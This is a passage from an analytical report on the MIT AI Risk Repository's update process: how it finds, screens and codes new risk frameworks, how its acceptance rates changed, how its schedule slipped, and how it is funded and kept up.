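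The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that most of the documents are American, in English and from the federal government, so the map does not represent AI governance worldwide. It also found that the model tends to report coverage wherever a document uses governance language. This makes the high ranking of governance failure especially doubtful, since nearly every law or policy in the collection uses such language. The low rankings are probably more reliable, because the model found little coverage there despite its tendency to over-report it.

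## How new frameworks are found, screened and added

Every framework added to the repository after Version 1 came from a recommendation. In the journal article, Slattery and colleagues describe the updates as an "ongoing expert consultation" and mention no repeat of their April 2024 database search.

### From suggestion to entry

When the team adds a document to the repository, it emails the authors to ask what else belongs there. Anyone can also suggest a document through a form on the website or by writing to the project lead, and team members ask experts informally, for example at roundtables on AI risk. Perlo and colleagues' paper on robots and other embodied AI, added in Version 4, could have come through any of these routes, but no source records who suggested it.

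At least one reviewer then checks the document against the inclusion rules. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the repository's public spreadsheet lists all inclusions and exclusions.

After Perlo and colleagues' paper passed screening, someone copied its risk categories into the spreadsheet in their original wording. Under the procedure used since Version 2, the same person coded each entry in both taxonomies and took any unclear ones to the core team. The entries became public in the next numbered release, on 4 December 2025.

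### What gets in

New documents must meet the original review's criteria, so they still have to classify AI risks across sectors and places. The team excludes documents that cover only a specific tool, such as the image generator DALL-E, or a single category of risk, such as types of unfair decision-making.

The team excludes summaries of other people's classifications because it wants each risk from its original source. It also excludes guides to assessing risk and papers that discuss the effects of AI without naming specific risks. It leaves out book chapters, theses and commentaries because its pilot searches suggested that these would add a lot of reading but few frameworks. It includes only documents in English because it lacks the resources to find and translate others.

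The team seems to apply the single-category rule loosely. All the codable entries from Hammond and colleagues' paper are about multi-agent risks, Ferrara's review is about malicious uses, and Coghlan and Parker's article is about harm to animals. Each work divides its subject into several kinds of harm, but that alone doesn't justify including it, because a classification of unfair decisions would do the same, and that is the team's own example of what to reject. The repository is better for having all three works, but including them makes it harder to justify rejecting other papers under the rule.

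Some of the additions in Version 4 are also borderline under the inclusion criteria. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists one framework for AI agents that do science and another for public chatbots. Both cover whole classes of system, so they don't break the rule on specific tools such as DALL-E, but they are much narrower than AI in general. The framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI describes six stages of risk management and classifies risks in only one of them.

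### Why the acceptance rate fell

Slattery and colleagues give screening figures for two periods.

| Period | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| March to December 2025 | 78 | 9 | 12% |
| Both periods | 122 | 31 | 25% |

Suggestions rose from about four a month to more than eight, while accepted documents fell from about two a month to one. The acceptance rate fell from 50% to 12%, a drop too large to be chance at these sample sizes. The earlier rate is close to that of the original review, in which the team read 91 documents in full and accepted 43 (47%), so the later rate needs explaining.

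Publicity may explain why suggestions doubled as the rate fell. The first suggestions may have come mostly from authors and specialists who knew what the team was looking for. As the repository became better known, more people may have sent in papers without checking the rules.

The team may also have run out of obvious omissions to add. At least six of the 13 frameworks added in Version 2 date from before 2024, so they already existed when the team ran its database search. Experts could name well-known works like these straight away, which left fewer to suggest later. New classifications may also be becoming more specialised, or the reviewers may have become stricter.

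The published figures can't settle this because Slattery and colleagues don't say how often each reason for rejection applied in each period, or whether the rejected documents came through the form, from authors or from other experts. They list only the main reasons, which include a focus on risk assessment, a focus on one category of risk, the wrong type of document and a lack of original content. If the public record includes dates and reasons, anyone could quickly count the rejections by period and reason.

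The lower rate also doesn't show that researchers are producing fewer broad classifications. The team only sees the documents people send, and nobody knows how many suitable ones it hasn't received.

### How it compares with a living systematic review

The idea of a living review comes from health research. In a 2017 methods paper, Elliott and colleagues define a living systematic review as one that its authors continually update with relevant new evidence as it becomes available. The authors usually rerun their searches at short, regular intervals, which they announce in advance. Slattery and colleagues cite that paper when they state their aim of maintaining a living review of AI risks.

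The repository has some of these features. The team keeps adding documents, applies its published criteria to them, and numbers and dates each version, but it does not repeat the search. The repository is a collection that began as a systematic review and has since grown through recommendations. Of the 74 frameworks in Version 4, 40 were recommended, nine of them for Version 1 and 31 since.

The team asks for recommendations by emailing people whose documents it has already included, and they will tend to name work from their own field and circle. If the team accepts that work, it then emails the people who wrote it. A good classification from a small institute with no links to this network could go unnoticed for years, whereas a database search would find it if its abstract contained the right words. The team also can't estimate how much it has missed, because it has no list of candidates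 from which to check a sample.

Personal connections could also affect which documents are included. Two of the repository's own authors co-wrote one included document, the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues. It may well deserve its place, but the published procedure has no special rule for screening the team's own work. Having an outside reviewer screen such documents would remove doubt about their inclusion.

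Recommendations require far less screening than database searches. For Version 1, the team screened 7,945 records to find 43 documents, or about 185 records for each one. Since then, it has needed about four suggestions per accepted document overall, and about nine in the second period. This comparison slightly overstates the work saved, because screeners rejected most of the Version 1 records after reading only a title and abstract, but the difference is still very large.

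The database search wasn't very reliable either. It found fewer than half of the documents in Version 1, and people later filled some of the gaps with older works added in Version 2. So the team had good reason to rely on recommendations, but not to drop the search altogether. The team could rerun the search once a year for new records only, using its earlier decisions to train the screening software. This would be much less work than the original search and would give the first real indication of what the recommendations miss.

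Recommendations can also be slow. Five of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 date from 2024 or earlier, so they had been available for at least 11 months. That is a long delay for a database that people use to keep up with new AI risks.

### Planned and actual updates

The team has described its schedule differently over time.

| Date | Stated schedule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | An update every quarter in 2025 | Two releases, in April and December 2025 |
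| April 2025 | Screening of suggestions about every three months | Eight months until the next release |
| March 2026 | Two review cycles a year | No new version listed by August 2026 |

In December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned quarterly updates that would add new frameworks and revise risk definitions where those frameworks required it. It also had a "stretch goal" for 2025, a major update that could add or remove categories. The team released half the planned updates and added one category, multi-agent risks.

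Two review cycles a year is a more realistic description of 2025. But a review cycle may not lead to a release. The team could screen a batch of suggestions and accept none, or accept a few and hold them for later. Neither would appear in the version history, so a user who sees no new version can't tell whether the team did a review.

A new version may have come out after August 2026, when the initiative's index of resources still listed none. The initiative's page about itself can't be used to date one, because it still gave Version 3's totals in November 2026.

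The team published a good deal else in 2026, including the journal article in March and, in April, the AI Risk Navigator and the larger governance map, produced with CSET. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) presented the Navigator as a first version in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, asked for comments by 1 June and planned to add more datasets.

The collection of mitigations has also grown, reaching more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks by November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*. This makes it larger than the risk database. A new taxonomy replaces the four groups in the earlier draft and sorts each measure by what it is meant to achieve and how it brings about change. Separate codes show who should carry out the measure, when in the AI lifecycle they should do so, which risk it addresses, and which part of risk management it supports.

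The team's other work may be why the risk database has stood still. The initiative's about page lists a core team of eight people and six lines of work, including a review of how companies respond to AI risks and a survey on emerging risks. Nobody on the team has publicly given this as the reason, but eight people can't keep everything current at once. Putting the other work first may even have been the right choice, since a user with 1,725 entries probably gains more from knowing what to do about them than from another hundred.

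### One person per entry

The team checks new material less thoroughly than it checked Version 1, at least at the selection stage. Two people screened titles and abstracts for Version 1, but a suggestion now needs only one reviewer. The two processes differ less than this suggests, because one person also did most of the full-text screening for Version 1. A second person repeated 10% of that screening, and the two agreed every time. Their agreement is reassuring but not strong evidence of reliability, since it covers only about nine of 91 documents.

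Relying on a single reviewer matters more now that most suggestions are rejected. The team turned down 69 documents between March and December 2025. Anyone browsing the database can notice a wrongly accepted document, but a wrong rejection stays hidden unless someone reads the public record and objects.

The sources differ on who extracts and codes the risks after selection. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's December 2024 update, one person does both. In the April 2025 edition of their paper, Slattery and colleagues wrote that one person had extracted all the risks and another had coded them. The journal article describes the larger team behind Version 1 and refers to the same procedures for updates. These accounts may describe different versions of the database, but the team should state which account applies to which version.

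A separate coder would at least read what the extractor had copied. If one person does both jobs, a missed category or a badly copied description can go straight into the database.

Having coders flag unclear entries for the team is sensible, but it only catches mistakes they suspect. For example, a coder might quickly classify "the model produces biased hiring recommendations" as "AI" and "unintentional", then wrongly choose between unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups without considering the other option. The coder wouldn't flag the entry, so the team wouldn't discuss it.

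Slattery and colleagues accept that duplicate extraction and coding would be safer. Doing this for all 1,725 entries would be a big job, but Version 4 added only a net 113 entries, which a second person could probably code in a day or two. The team could also have a language model code each new entry, then discuss the entries where its coding differs from the human coder's. The team already uses a language model to rate governance documents. The model has made mistakes in that work, but it could still help identify entries the human coder should recheck.

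### Money and upkeep

Slattery and colleagues don't say how much money Coefficient Giving provided or how long it will last. They acknowledge that the repository's future depends on continued institutional support, and they have tried to make it easier to maintain with the public form, a standard extraction template and written coding procedures.

If the team can no longer keep the repository up to date, it promises to state clearly on the website whether the repository is still active or has become a static archive. This is a good promise, and more than many academic databases offer, but the team doesn't say how many months without an update would make the repository an archive. It could go on calling the database "living" for years while intending to return to it. In June 2026, six months after the last release, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still described it as "a regularly updated source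 of information about new risks and research". Showing the date of the last screening round at the top of the page would let users judge whether the repository is still active.

The open licence is probably a better safeguard than the promise. The initiative publishes its data under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt it if they give credit, and has also put it on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive. If the team stopped work, another group could continue with the spreadsheet, rules and search terms. That group would still have to find its own money and people, and learn the coders' unwritten habits from the entries.
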